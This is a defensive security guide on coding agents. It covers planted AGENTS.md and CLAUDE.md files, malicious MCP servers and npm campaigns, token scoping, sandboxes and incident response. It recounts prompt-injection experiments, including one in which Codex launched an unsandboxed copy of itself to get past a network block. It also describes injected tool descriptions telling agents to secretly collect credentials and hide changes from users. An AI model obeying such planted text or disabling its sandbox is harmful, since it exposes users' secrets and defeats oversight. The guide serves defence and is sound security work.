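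## Checking the instruction files, settings and tool servers that agents load

A coding agent automatically loads several files at the start of every session. Some contain instructions in plain English, and others contain commands that run without further input. Attackers changed both kinds of file in 2026, sometimes through a malicious package and once through a text file in a Downloads folder.

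### What a session loads

The table covers common coding agents and the editors and tools around them. The symbol `~` stands for the developer's home folder.

| What loads | Examples | What it can do | Who or what can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instructions | `AGENTS.md` for Codex, Cursor and others; `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code | Steer the agent's work for the whole session | Anyone who can change the repository, any program the developer runs, and websites if the folder is Downloads |
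| Project settings | `.claude/settings.json` | Run commands through hooks, or send the agent's requests to another server | Anyone who can change the repository, any program the developer runs, and the agent |
| Machine-wide settings | `~/.codex/config.toml`, `~/.claude/settings.json` | Do the same in every project | Any program the developer runs, and the agent |
| MCP servers | Entries in `~/.cursor/mcp.json` and similar files | Start a program and add its tools to what the model reads | Whoever can edit the entry, and the server's author or operator |
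| Editor tasks | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Run a command when the folder opens | Anyone who can change the repository, and any program the developer runs |
| Git settings | `.git/config` | Name programs for Git to start | Any program the developer runs, and whoever packed the folder if it arrived as files |

Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` where it finds no `CLAUDE.md`. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains, based on Anthropic's documentation, that it looks in the folder where the session starts and in every folder above it. An `AGENTS.md` in Downloads therefore also affects sessions started in subfolders of Downloads, and one in the home folder could affect many projects. A personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` does not prevent this.

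Project instructions also stay in an agent's context longer than most of what it reads. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the older part with a summary but keeps the contents of `AGENTS.md`, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026). In December 2025 Prompt Security showed that VS Code's chat loaded a repository's `AGENTS.md` automatically. In its demonstration, a harmless-looking file led the agent to email internal data outside the organisation.

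Agents often use Git in the background to check which files have changed, and a line in `.git/config` can make Git start a program during that check. An ordinary clone does not copy the sender's `.git/config`, but a zip archive, shared drive or USB stick can include it. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* passes on advice from the company Manifold Security to inspect this file before starting an agent in a folder that came from such an archive, drive or stick.

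### How a folder becomes trusted

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex ignores an `AGENTS.md` unless the folder is trusted, and that a user who has already worked in Downloads has made that folder trusted. Because trust applies to the folder, it also covers files added later. New files in a project usually come through a repository that records who added them, but Downloads has no such record, and a web page can save a file there under any name.

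*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a test of this by the news site BleepingComputer. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files to Downloads without asking by default, although they show a notification. Brave asked for approval first.

The attacker still needs someone to start an agent in that folder. People do this to tidy their downloads or work on a file they have just saved. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports that about half of the company's customers run a coding agent there. That is a share of customers, so the share of individual developers could be much lower. About a quarter of the agent sessions Forever observed opened a real browser, so an agent could trigger the download with nobody watching the screen.

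### Forever Security's experiment

Forever's monitoring software for AI agents stopped a customer's agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from a 13-kilobyte `AGENTS.md` in the customer's Downloads folder. Most of the file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines, and the harmful section was near the end. Nobody could establish how the file got there, though Forever later showed that a website could have put it there.

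Two of the company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then ran the attacker's unaltered file in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task. The attack proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Codex read the file, which presented the installation as preparation for the user's task.
2. Codex added an MCP server called `project-tools` to its machine-wide settings. The command that started this server installed `function-color`.
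3. Codex's sandbox blocked network access, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off.
4. The installation went ahead. From then on, every Codex session on the machine would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

Codex ran the specified program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex refused a short request to install a package, so the file's length and dull tone helped the attack.

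Accounts differ on why Codex switched off its protections. Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying the model wrote the necessary option itself, while David attributes it to the file's instructions. If the model wrote the option itself, a scanner that searched instruction files for that option would miss it.

The real package might have done little harm on the customer's machine, because the attacker's command used `launchctl`, a macOS program, while David notes that the campaign behind `function-color` delivers malware to Windows. Another attacker could easily name a different package.

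For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own `CLAUDE.md` with an instruction to change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting for the server that receives the agent's requests. The file described the new address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. Its requests then went to the researchers' server along with the user's login token, which the researchers used successfully with Anthropic's real service.

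The false server could also reply with commands for Claude Code to run in the next session. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra had warned in May that a rogue server might send malicious instructions back to an agent. Forever also got its code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) says code ran about half the time, but Markovic and Cornelißen both say that figure is how often Claude Code changed its settings.

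The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the gap between 90% and 50% does not measure how much safer it is, because the two agents faced different attacks. A criminal wrote the Codex file to install a package, and researchers wrote the Claude Code file to redirect requests.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Neither company commented on the research, but both already advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

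The researchers' conclusion seems too strong. Windows and macOS can mark files that a browser downloads, and an agent could ask the user before following instructions in a marked file. Vendors could also require approval for every change to an agent's own settings, through a prompt that the model cannot bypass. Neither measure would interfere with instruction files that arrive through Git.

### The tool server planted by SANDWORM_MODE

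A malicious package can edit these files directly, without having to get a model to do it. In February 2026, Socket exposed SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign of this kind that used 19 npm packages. Many of the packages, such as `claud-code` and `suport-color`, had names close to those of popular tools.

According to Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), the malware first collected npm tokens, GitHub tokens and other secrets. It then paused so that automated tests of the package would end before the rest of the attack began. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines and that the malware skipped it in build pipelines.

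After the pause, the malware saved a small MCP server in `~/.dev-utils/`, which sounds like an ordinary developer's folder. It looked for the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf and added this server alongside the legitimate ones.

MCP servers supply a description of each tool for the model to read. The attackers had added the same paragraph to every description on their server. In it, they told the agent that it first had to read SSH keys, cloud credentials, npm tokens and `.env` files (where projects often keep passwords), then pass the contents to the tool in a field called `context` without mentioning this to the user.

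This part of the attack may have been unfinished. Raj found that the server saved the credentials in a local file, but found no code that sent the file to the attackers. CrowdStrike describes the server as a way to exfiltrate credentials, but Raj describes the code in more detail. The attackers could have added the missing step later, and other parts of the malware did send out stolen secrets.

The malware also changed the template folder that Git copies into each new or cloned repository. The scripts it planted there ran whenever the developer committed or pushed code. They put the malicious dependency back into the project if someone had removed it, and sent any npm tokens to the attackers. Uninstalling `suport-color` would not have removed the tool server, its entries in several programs' settings, or the Git scripts.

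### Settings changed by Mini Shai-Hulud

The Mini Shai-Hulud malware of May 2026 wrote a Claude Code settings file and a VS Code task file into its victims' repositories, according to the security company Securonix. The settings file contained a hook that ran at the start of each session, and the VS Code task ran whenever someone opened the folder. Both restarted the malware, which then collected any credentials that had become available since the first infection. Deleting only the Claude Code settings file would have left the VS Code task working.

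Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a wave of the campaign that began with the npm account of the maintainer atool. A hook started a program that read more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations without showing anything in the terminal. The SANDWORM_MODE attack had planted its tool server three months earlier, although Sonar calls this wave the first real supply-chain attack built to persist through coding-agent sessions.

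The infection also reached people who had never installed the package. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware wrote the editor task to as many as fifty branches in every repository the victim's GitHub account could access. A colleague could start the malware by opening an infected branch, even after someone had cleaned the main one. The method was copied from an earlier campaign that researchers had traced in more than 1,900 public repositories.

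Packages can also leave instructions for the agent. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a library that checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, wrote an `AGENTS.md` file. According to a summary on daily.dev, the file directed Codex to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to Go programs, and leave the change out of its commit messages. The attack also used code comments to influence the AI model that summarised the changes for reviewers.

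OpenAI concluded that this risk was not much greater than that of any compromised dependency. That is fair for the first machine, where a malicious library can already run code. However, the delay would have entered the project under the developer's name and stayed there after someone removed the library.

### Servers that change after approval

Developers usually examine an MCP server once, when they add it. If the command that starts a local server names a package without a version, a later session may run a newer release. Users cannot pin a remote server to a version, and its operator can change the code or the tool descriptions at any time. The protocol also lets a server announce new tools during a session.

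The best-known case is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package for sending email through the service Postmark, which Koi exposed in September 2025. The publisher had no connection with Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as promised, and the next one added one line that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Reviewing an earlier version would not have revealed the attack, and users had little reason to notice the change because their emails still arrived.

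A genuine server that never changes can still pass hostile text to an agent. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes an experiment with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Researchers at the security company Tenet wrote fake reports with a "Resolution" section that directed the agent to run a diagnostic package. Agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code. By 17 June 2026, Tenet had identified 2,388 organisations that exposed the identifiers needed to send reports to their Sentry projects. Pinning the server's version would not prevent this attack, but requiring approval before each command would give the developer a chance to question an instruction in an error report to install software.

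### What monitoring can detect

Security software has trouble distinguishing these attacks from normal work, because coding agents also edit settings, start programs and run commands, and build pipelines publish packages all day. CrowdStrike investigated 14 things that SANDWORM_MODE did. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two of them were clear enough to become alerts for customers.

Securonix uses a narrower rule that detects programs such as Node or a command shell changing Claude Code or VS Code settings during or soon after an npm installation. This rule suits Mini Shai-Hulud, but SANDWORM_MODE waited at least two days on developers' machines before changing any settings. CrowdStrike notes that such a delay can be longer than a company keeps its logs, and recommends recording the normal agent settings and tool servers in each environment. A team can keep such a record for a handful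 of files much more easily than for everything its developers do.

### Checks before and after a session

The safest place to start an agent is the root folder of a known project. For a quick job on a downloaded file, the developer can create an empty folder and move only that file into it. The following places deserve a first check, and then another whenever something changes:

| Place | What to look for |
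|---|---|
| Downloads and the home folder | An `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the developer did not write |
| `~/.codex/config.toml` | Unknown entries under `mcp_servers`, or a changed `chatgpt_base_url` |
| Claude Code's project and personal settings | Unknown hooks, or an unexpected `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` |
| Settings of Cursor, Windsurf, Continue and Claude Desktop | MCP servers that nobody remembers adding |
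| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Tasks that run when the folder opens |
| `~/.git-templates/` and Git's `init.templateDir` setting | Scripts that run on commit or push |

**Review in the repository.** Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend a policy that lists which agent files a repository may contain and requires a review before anyone merges a change to them. On GitHub, a team can name owners for these files and require their approval for changes to protected branches. Required approval would have made it harder for MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE to add its hook to cryptocurrency firms' repositories with one developer's access. It does not protect other branches, where Mini Shai-Hulud left many of its copies. Before opening a colleague's branch in an editor or agent, a developer can use GitHub's website to compare its agent files with those on the main branch.

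Machine-wide settings don't go through repository review, so a team needs another way to notice changes, such as comparing each file daily with an approved copy. The team should store the approved copies where the developer's account can't change them, because malware running under that account could otherwise alter both versions. The comparison should also report new files, since an attacker may add an `AGENTS.md` where none existed. Agents often save harmless preferences in these files, so the comparison can focus on hooks, server addresses and MCP entries.

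**Fixed server versions.** For an npm-based MCP server, the start command might take one of three forms:

```
npx -y <server>              (may run a newer release)
npx -y <server>@<version>    (one release, but its dependencies can change)
node <installed server>      (installed earlier from a lockfile)
```

The third form gives the most control. A remote server needs a different check. The team can save its tool descriptions and stop using the server if they change without explanation. This would catch a paragraph like SANDWORM_MODE's, but not a server that secretly copies each email, because the operator can add that behavior without changing the descriptions.

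**Any change to an agent's instructions, hooks or servers should require a person's approval.** Claude Code normally asks before making a change like the one in Forever's test, but users who approve everything automatically lose that protection. The person also needs to see the exact change, because a request to "configure the company gateway" can sound reasonable even when the address does not belong to the company.

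## Limiting what a compromised tool can reach

Even careful developers will sometimes run malicious code, and the damage depends on what that code can reach. In spring 2026, an npm package called codexui-android could steal its users' Codex logins by reading a single unprotected file.

### A working tool that copied logins

codexui-android gave Codex users a web page from which they could run the agent remotely. It worked as advertised and had about 29,000 downloads a week, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security company Aikido discovered what else it did. Eriksen, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, gives a slightly lower figure of 27,000 downloads.

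Each time the package started, it read `auth.json`, a file where Codex can store the user's login, and sent the whole file to a server. The server's name imitated Sentry, an error-reporting service. The package also used the real Sentry, so a developer watching its network traffic would probably have noticed nothing odd.

The code that stole the logins was in the npm package but never in the public GitHub repository, so a developer had to compare the two to find it. The author also left a source map in the package, a file that links published code to the original. A comment in it describes sending the tokens "always, independent of Sentry", which makes an accident unlikely.

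Two Android apps from the same author downloaded the newest version of the package when they started. A scan of the apps before publication would have missed the theft because the malicious code arrived later. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that the apps had more than 60,000 combined downloads.

Eriksen describes about a month of harmless releases followed by about a month of theft. Corgea, a security company, dates the first version to 10 April and Aikido's report of the theft to 27 May, so the two periods together lasted only 47 days. The software's author registered the server's domain two days after the first release. This is weak evidence of an early plan, because the author also used the domain in a social media profile.

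The package's author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that statement with one promising to investigate and remove the "affected functionality". The author also denied sharing the data with third parties but never explained why the package collected it. The package was still available on npm when The Hacker News reported the case in June. Neither Eriksen nor The Hacker News mentions a response from OpenAI.

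### Why the login file was valuable

Codex can keep its login in a plain-text file that any program running under the developer's account can read. The file contains an access token and a refresh token that can renew it. OpenAI's *Authentication* tells users to treat the file like a password.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* gives instructions for when a refresh token has expired or been revoked, so Eriksen's claim that the token does not expire seems too strong. But Codex renews a login more than about eight days old, and a thief could keep renewing a stolen one the same way. While the victim kept using codexui-android, the thief also received any replacement tokens, because the package sent the file every time it started.

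OpenAI warns against using one login file on two machines, because one may renew the token first and leave the other unable to renew it. If a thief uses a copy of the file, the victim might therefore have to sign in again. An unexpected sign-in request could be a sign of theft, although most people would probably ignore it.

Ordinary credential-stealing malware now looks for these files too. On 15 October, the security company Symantec described one example, called Aoki (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also takes Claude and ChatGPT cookies, two Codex settings files, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants. Symantec does not know who operates it.

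A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point had found a stealer called Aokigahara with similar targets. Despite the name, it may not be the same malware. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* (Rubín) finds that other stealers also collect data from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Cline, including prompt histories and MCP settings. People paste passwords into prompts, so a history can contain credentials for services unrelated to AI.

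### What one stolen token opens

A token's scope is what its holder can do with it. Suppose a company has 200 private repositories on GitHub and uses a coding agent to fix bugs in one of them. Malware copies the agent's token, and the company notices 24 hours later.

The table compares two tokens the agent might have had. The first comes from an organisation owner's command-line login, like the token attackers took from LiteLLM in October. The second belongs to a GitHub App, which gives a program its own identity. This token can read one repository and push branches to it, and it expires after an hour.

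| What the thief tries | Organisation owner's token | Token for one repository and one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Copy private code | All 200 repositories | One repository |
| Change the main branch | Possible in every repository, if necessary after turning off its protections | Blocked if the branch requires a review |
| Collect pipeline secrets | Add a job to any repository and read the secrets available to it | Cannot add a job, but an existing job may run altered scripts from a new branch |
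| Change the organisation | Invite members, add keys and remove restrictions, if the token includes administrative rights | Not possible |
| Keep using the token | For the full 24 hours, and until somebody revokes it | Until 11:00 at the latest |
| Leave something behind | New accounts, keys and jobs | A branch with malicious code |

Multiplying repositories by hours gives 4,800 for the first token and at most one for the second. This calculation overstates the value of the time limit, because a script can copy a repository in minutes. An attacker with an owner's token that lasted only an hour could still do most of the damage in the first column, so limiting scope is more urgent than shortening the token's life.

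The second token also needs supporting branch rules. If pipeline jobs on any branch can read secrets, a thief can push an altered test script and let a job run it with access to them. The company should keep deployment and publishing secrets away from jobs that run on unreviewed branches.

Narrow scopes take time to set up, and the agent will sometimes fail because a permission is missing, so developers often grant everything. They can instead start with read access and add each permission when a task needs it. An attacker with read access can still do harm if the files contain other credentials, as with the key that Fireworks AI exposed.

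OpenAI's experience with the TanStack attack in May shows how access rights can limit a loss. The malware infected two employees' devices and reached some of the internal repositories those employees could open. OpenAI says the attackers took only limited credential material from those repositories. The following week, one infected device at GitHub led to the theft of about 3,800 repositories. The two attacks differed in too many other ways to conclude that access rights explain the gap in losses, and both accounts come from the companies themselves.

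### Short-lived tokens

An expiry date limits the harm from a stolen token even if the company never notices the theft. It also helps when people forget to revoke a token, like LiteLLM's master key, which still worked 136 days after it leaked.

Okta, an identity company, examined browser login tokens stolen from 5,871 machines and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. That day, 164 of the 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts (29%) had not yet expired, along with 16 of the 32 for Cursor (50%) and 9,213 of the 9,829 for Google accounts of all kinds (94%). These shares depend on the providers' expiry rules and on how long ago the malware took each token. An unexpired token may still fail because the user has logged out or the provider has revoked it.

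Short token lifetimes can interrupt automated jobs, which stop when a token expires unless something renews it. Codex offers access tokens for such jobs, and OpenAI's *Access tokens* recommends lifetimes such as 7, 30, 60 or 90 days. Users can set a lifetime as short as one day or choose no expiry. A one-day token suits a trial run, but a nightly job needs a longer-lived token or a reliable way to replace expired ones.

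A system that issues tokens that last an hour needs its own credential, which for a GitHub App is a private key. If that key is on the agent's machine, a thief can steal it and keep creating new tokens. The key should be kept on a separate server that sends the agent only the tokens.

Short lifetimes don't help against malware that uses a token immediately, as happened at TanStack. Revocation can also be slow. Aikido found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google first declined to fix this, then later classified it as an urgent bug. Researchers had earlier measured a four-second delay for Amazon's keys.

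### Accounts for programs

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If a company's documentation agent has its own account with access to only one repository, someone who steals its token cannot use it to open the private projects of the engineer who set it up. The logs also separate the agent's actions from the engineer's, which makes unusual behaviour easier to spot.

Some tokens that look like service credentials still carry a person's identity. A Codex access token represents the ChatGPT user who created it, and anyone who holds it can start Codex runs as that user. An administrator who needs one for a build job should therefore consider creating it from an account with fewer rights. OpenAI also advises against sharing one person's token among unrelated teams.

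Service accounts may need paid licences, and each needs a named person to review its access. Without that review, an account can accumulate permissions over the years and stay active after the project ends. A company that uses one powerful service account for all its agents gains little over using an employee's account.

### Storing logins in the system keychain

Operating systems have a protected store for passwords and tokens, called Keychain on a Mac and Credential Manager on Windows. Codex can use it instead of `auth.json` with this line in its settings:

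```
cli_auth_credentials_store = "keyring"
```

The code in codexui-android stopped if `auth.json` did not exist, so this setting would have blocked it on a laptop. The value `auto` is less reliable because Codex falls back to the plaintext file when the store is unavailable. After changing the setting, a developer should check that no old copy of `auth.json` remains.

Using the keychain takes almost no effort on a personal computer. It is harder on a server with no desktop session, and OpenAI's instructions for build machines require the plaintext file.

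The protection against other malware varies by operating system. A Mac can ask the user before a different program reads a stored item. On Windows and many Linux desktops, another program running as the same user can often read the item once the user has logged in. Moving the login does not protect API keys in `.env` files, which Aoki also takes. Once a program loads a credential into memory, malware can read it there, as DUSTMAKER did on GitHub's build machines.

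### A proxy that adds the credential

A credential proxy lets a program use a token without ever holding it. Claude Code has a version of this for the shell commands its agent runs, which it calls masking. In its documentation of October 2026, Anthropic describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The developer names the credential, for example the variable `GH_TOKEN`, and the servers that may receive it.
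2. Claude Code starts the command with a placeholder in that variable.
3. The command puts the placeholder in a request to GitHub.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request and checks the destination.
5. If the destination is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

Malware that copies the variable gets only the placeholder, which is useless on another machine. But while the malicious command is running, it can still send requests through the proxy and do whatever the token permits. A proxy therefore works best with a token that has few permissions.

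Setting this up takes some care. The proxy has to read encrypted traffic, which requires an experimental setting. If the developer doesn't specify which servers should receive a credential, the proxy adds it to requests to every allowed server. The developer can supply a pattern to find a credential inside a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets the command read the real file. File masking works only on Linux and in WSL2, Windows' Linux environment. On a Mac, the command cannot read the file at all, so a tool that needs it will fail.

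Developers who find this too complicated can deny access to credentials instead. Before it runs a command, Claude Code can hide files and remove environment variables that the developer has listed. It has no built-in list of credentials, so the developer has to think of each one.

### What the sandboxes restrict by default

Claude Code and Codex both use operating system features to confine the commands their agents run. These limits apply even if an injected instruction has led the model to treat a command as harmless. The table gives the defaults on a developer's own machine. The Codex defaults come mainly from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026.

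| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Files that commands can read | Almost everything the user can read | Almost everything the user can read |
| Files that commands can change | The current folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | No servers until the user approves them | Off |
| Protected files in the project | Agent settings, skills, editor tasks, Git's settings and hooks | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
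| Platforms | Mac, Linux and WSL2 | Mac, Linux and Windows |

By default, commands in both products can read almost every file, including SSH keys. The network block is meant to stop a malicious command from sending the keys anywhere. If the developer turns on network access without changing the file settings, a malicious command can read the keys and send them out.

Without its sandbox, Claude Code relies on the user's approval. In Manual mode, it asks before its file tools read or write outside the current folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can.

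A stricter setup for Claude Code might include these settings:

```
sandbox.enabled                    true
sandbox.failIfUnavailable          true
sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands   false
sandbox.credentials                deny ~/.ssh, ~/.aws/credentials, NPM_TOKEN
```

Without the second line, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start. The third line stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The fourth line covers only shell commands, so Claude's file-reading tool needs a separate rule for the same files.

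Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026. One example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent edit a project but not read its `.env` files. Another denies access to the rest of the disk, except for the files that common tools need.

Many tools and processes run outside these sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers or hooks, so the MCP server that SANDWORM_MODE planted would have run with the developer's full access. Codex's profiles don't cover MCP servers either. An agent's sandbox would not have contained codexui-android or the tampered Claude Code extension, because the developer or the editor started them directly. In Forever Security's test, Codex got around its network block by starting a second copy of itself without the sandbox.

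### Network limits

An allowlist of servers can stop malware from sending out what it has read. If a developer had run codexui-android behind a firewall that allowed only OpenAI's servers, their tokens would not have been stolen. A developer who approved each new address by hand might have let the theft through, because the tokens were sent to an address that looked like Sentry's.

Including large sites in an allowlist weakens it because malware can upload stolen data to them, as the Nx malware did on GitHub. Anthropic warns that allowing all of `github.com` can let data be stolen this way. Anthropic's proxy normally checks only the server name that a program gives and doesn't look inside the encrypted connection, so a program may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one on the same hosting network.

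A company can reduce this risk by copying approved packages to its own mirror and letting agents download only from there. For jobs that need GitHub, a proxy can inspect the traffic and allow access only to the company's repositories. Both the mirror and the proxy need maintenance, and a mirror that automatically copies every new release will also copy malicious ones.

### Separate machines for untrusted work

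A developer can confine an entire tool, including its extensions and MCP servers, by running it in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own view of files and programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and generally provides stronger separation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated machines, with separate machines for users or jobs that must not share data.

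How well a container protects the developer depends mostly on what the developer puts inside it. A container that can open the whole home folder offers almost no protection for credentials, and one that can control Docker on the host can usually take over the host. To test an unfamiliar package, a container needs only a copy of one project and a limited network connection. It should hold no real keys, and the developer can delete it after the test.

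Codex's sandbox sometimes can't run inside a container. OpenAI suggests turning the sandbox off in that case if the container provides the isolation, but warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. A separate Codex account with a low spending limit would make that login less valuable to an attacker.

Codex's cloud service splits each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and the project's secrets to install dependencies. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from instructions the agent reads in the project. It protects them less from a malicious package, whose install script would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. Projects should therefore give the setup phase only the secrets needed for installation.

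Separate machines take longer to start and use more memory, and developers have to move finished work between them. The inconvenience is easier to justify for a stranger's coding test or an unknown model than for daily work on a familiar project.

### Model gateways

A model gateway lets a company keep its provider keys in fewer places, because developers' laptops need only a key to the gateway. The company can revoke one person's key without disturbing anyone else. But a single break-in at the gateway can expose the keys for every provider, along with any prompts and answers the gateway stores.

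Even a fully patched gateway has no protection against someone who has its administrator key. On a typical gateway, that person can:

- create new keys, raise spending limits and use every AI account behind the gateway
- read usage records and any stored conversations
- change which server receives requests for a model

Redirecting a popular model name to an attacker's server is especially dangerous for coding agents, and it doesn't require a vulnerability. The attacker receives the source code in developers' prompts and chooses the replies, which can include commands for an agent to run. The developers' settings would look normal because their agents would still be contacting the company's gateway.

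The administrator key should be used only for administration, and only from an internal network. Each developer and application can have a separate key with its own budget and list of models. Spending caps set with the AI providers add protection that a gateway administrator cannot remove. With four providers capped at $500 a day each, a thief could spend at most $2,000 a day. The caps can also cut off legitimate work during a busy week.

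Network limits work well for gateways because a gateway needs to contact only a few servers: its AI providers, its database and perhaps a logging service. A firewall on a different machine can block everything else. This should stop an attacker from redirecting a model to an unknown server, and would probably have stopped the March version of the LiteLLM malware from sending out keys it found on a gateway. A company can also run separate gateways for production and experiments, with different provider keys, so a break-in at one doesn't expose both.

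### Prompts that nobody reads

Developers who see dozens of approval requests a day will start clicking "yes" automatically, a problem Anthropic's documentation acknowledges as "prompt fatigue". This is a serious objection to any defence that depends on approval prompts.

A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, and ask only when a command needs to connect to a new server or run outside the sandbox. Similarly, when OpenAI's own staff use Codex, everyday actions proceed while riskier ones stop for review.

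Some convenient settings let Claude Code run commands outside the sandbox without asking. If a user has permanently approved every command that starts with `curl`, a common download program, that approval also applies outside the sandbox. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code retries blocked commands outside the sandbox. Companies can disable these retries for all their developers through centrally managed settings.

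Codex can also send approval requests to a second AI model, which checks them for data theft, credential searches and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. Using a model avoids the problem of bored human reviewers, but hostile text might mislead it, and it reviews only actions that already need approval.

### Agents that need real access

An agent that can't run the tests or reach the database may be of little use. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that have problems in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work, most database programs can't connect, and on a Mac, Git over SSH and some cloud tools are affected too. Developers with a deadline will be tempted to turn the sandbox off.

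Developers can instead exempt individual commands from the sandbox, but even this can give the agent more access than it appears to. If a developer exempts `docker compose`, which starts containers from a settings file in the project, the agent can rewrite that file and then run the command outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Requiring approval for each such command helps if the developer also checks the file.

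Developers can avoid much of the conflict by separating tasks according to the access they need. To fix a bug, an agent needs the code, the tests and perhaps a database of made-up records. It doesn't need the publish token, because the build pipeline can release the fix after a person has reviewed it. An agent that writes a sales report can use a read-only database account that hides customers' names.

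Some work, such as finding the cause of an outage, still requires access to live systems. The developer can give the agent a read-only token that expires after an hour, watch the session, and make any changes personally. This is slower than letting the agent apply the fix, and during a severe outage a company may reasonably decide that the delay is worse than the added risk of giving the agent write access.

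## Responding after a malicious version has run

On 21 October 2026, attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after uploading LiteLLM 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) attributes this finding to the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz. PyPI had frozen the release at 13:23 UTC, so a team that heard about the attack at that moment had less than three hours to revoke its keys.

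The attackers checked which of Amazon's AI models each account could use, which Wiz considers typical of LLMjacking. Wiz cannot see every cloud account, so the first use of a stolen key may have come earlier than it observed. Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads, some of which were probably repeated automated builds. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### The order of response

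1. Establish whether the malicious version ran, and on which machines. This determines which credentials the attacker could have taken.
2. Disconnect those machines from the network but leave them switched on. This cuts off a backdoor without erasing evidence in memory.
3. Copy the logs, the malicious files and a list of running programs, because cleaning the machine may destroy them.
4. From a different, clean machine, revoke every credential that the malware could reach. Malware on the infected machine could read a new password or token as the user creates it.
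5. Remove whatever the attacker left behind, or erase the machine and rebuild it. Only then should it receive new credentials.
6. Search the records of each service for signs that somebody used the stolen credentials.

A team can divide the third and fourth steps between two people. Someone working alone should spend a few minutes on evidence and then start revoking credentials, because a thief can use a copied key without access to the infected laptop. LiteLLM and the security company CloudSEK advise replacing credentials without waiting for proof of misuse.

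After the attack on its extension store, Cursor put these steps in a different order, with cleaning before replacing credentials. This was possibly because the tampered extension collected only the names of credentials, so the main danger was that attackers would later use the backdoor to steal the values. Most credential stealers take the values immediately, which makes revocation more urgent than cleaning.

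### Finding out whether it ran

A version number in a lockfile shows that a project requested a package, but not that anyone ran it. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) distinguishes between software that a machine downloaded, cached, executed or only referred to. To tell these apart, investigators compare build logs and package caches with the times when the malicious version was available.

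In the October attack, PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, but *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Docker labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images until 14:20. A company whose servers fetched `latest` might therefore have run the malware even if 1.107.0 appeared nowhere in its settings. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) says the Docker images were malicious from 11:46 and that LiteLLM's separate registry for enterprise customers was unaffected.

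Which machines to check also depends on what triggers the malware. The March version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so a machine that installed it on 24 March could still have lost credentials a week later. Corgea (2026) points out that the machines to check are those that started Python after the file arrived, which may be many more than those that ran an installation that day.

The evidence doesn't last long, because GitHub deletes pipeline logs after 90 days by default and many build machines exist for only one job. Logs from 24 March would have been deleted on about 22 June, seven weeks before CloudSEK published its list of exposed organisations. CloudSEK treats a company's exposure as unknown if its logs are missing. Replacing that company's credentials is usually less work than trying to reconstruct what happened.

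### Revoking credentials completely

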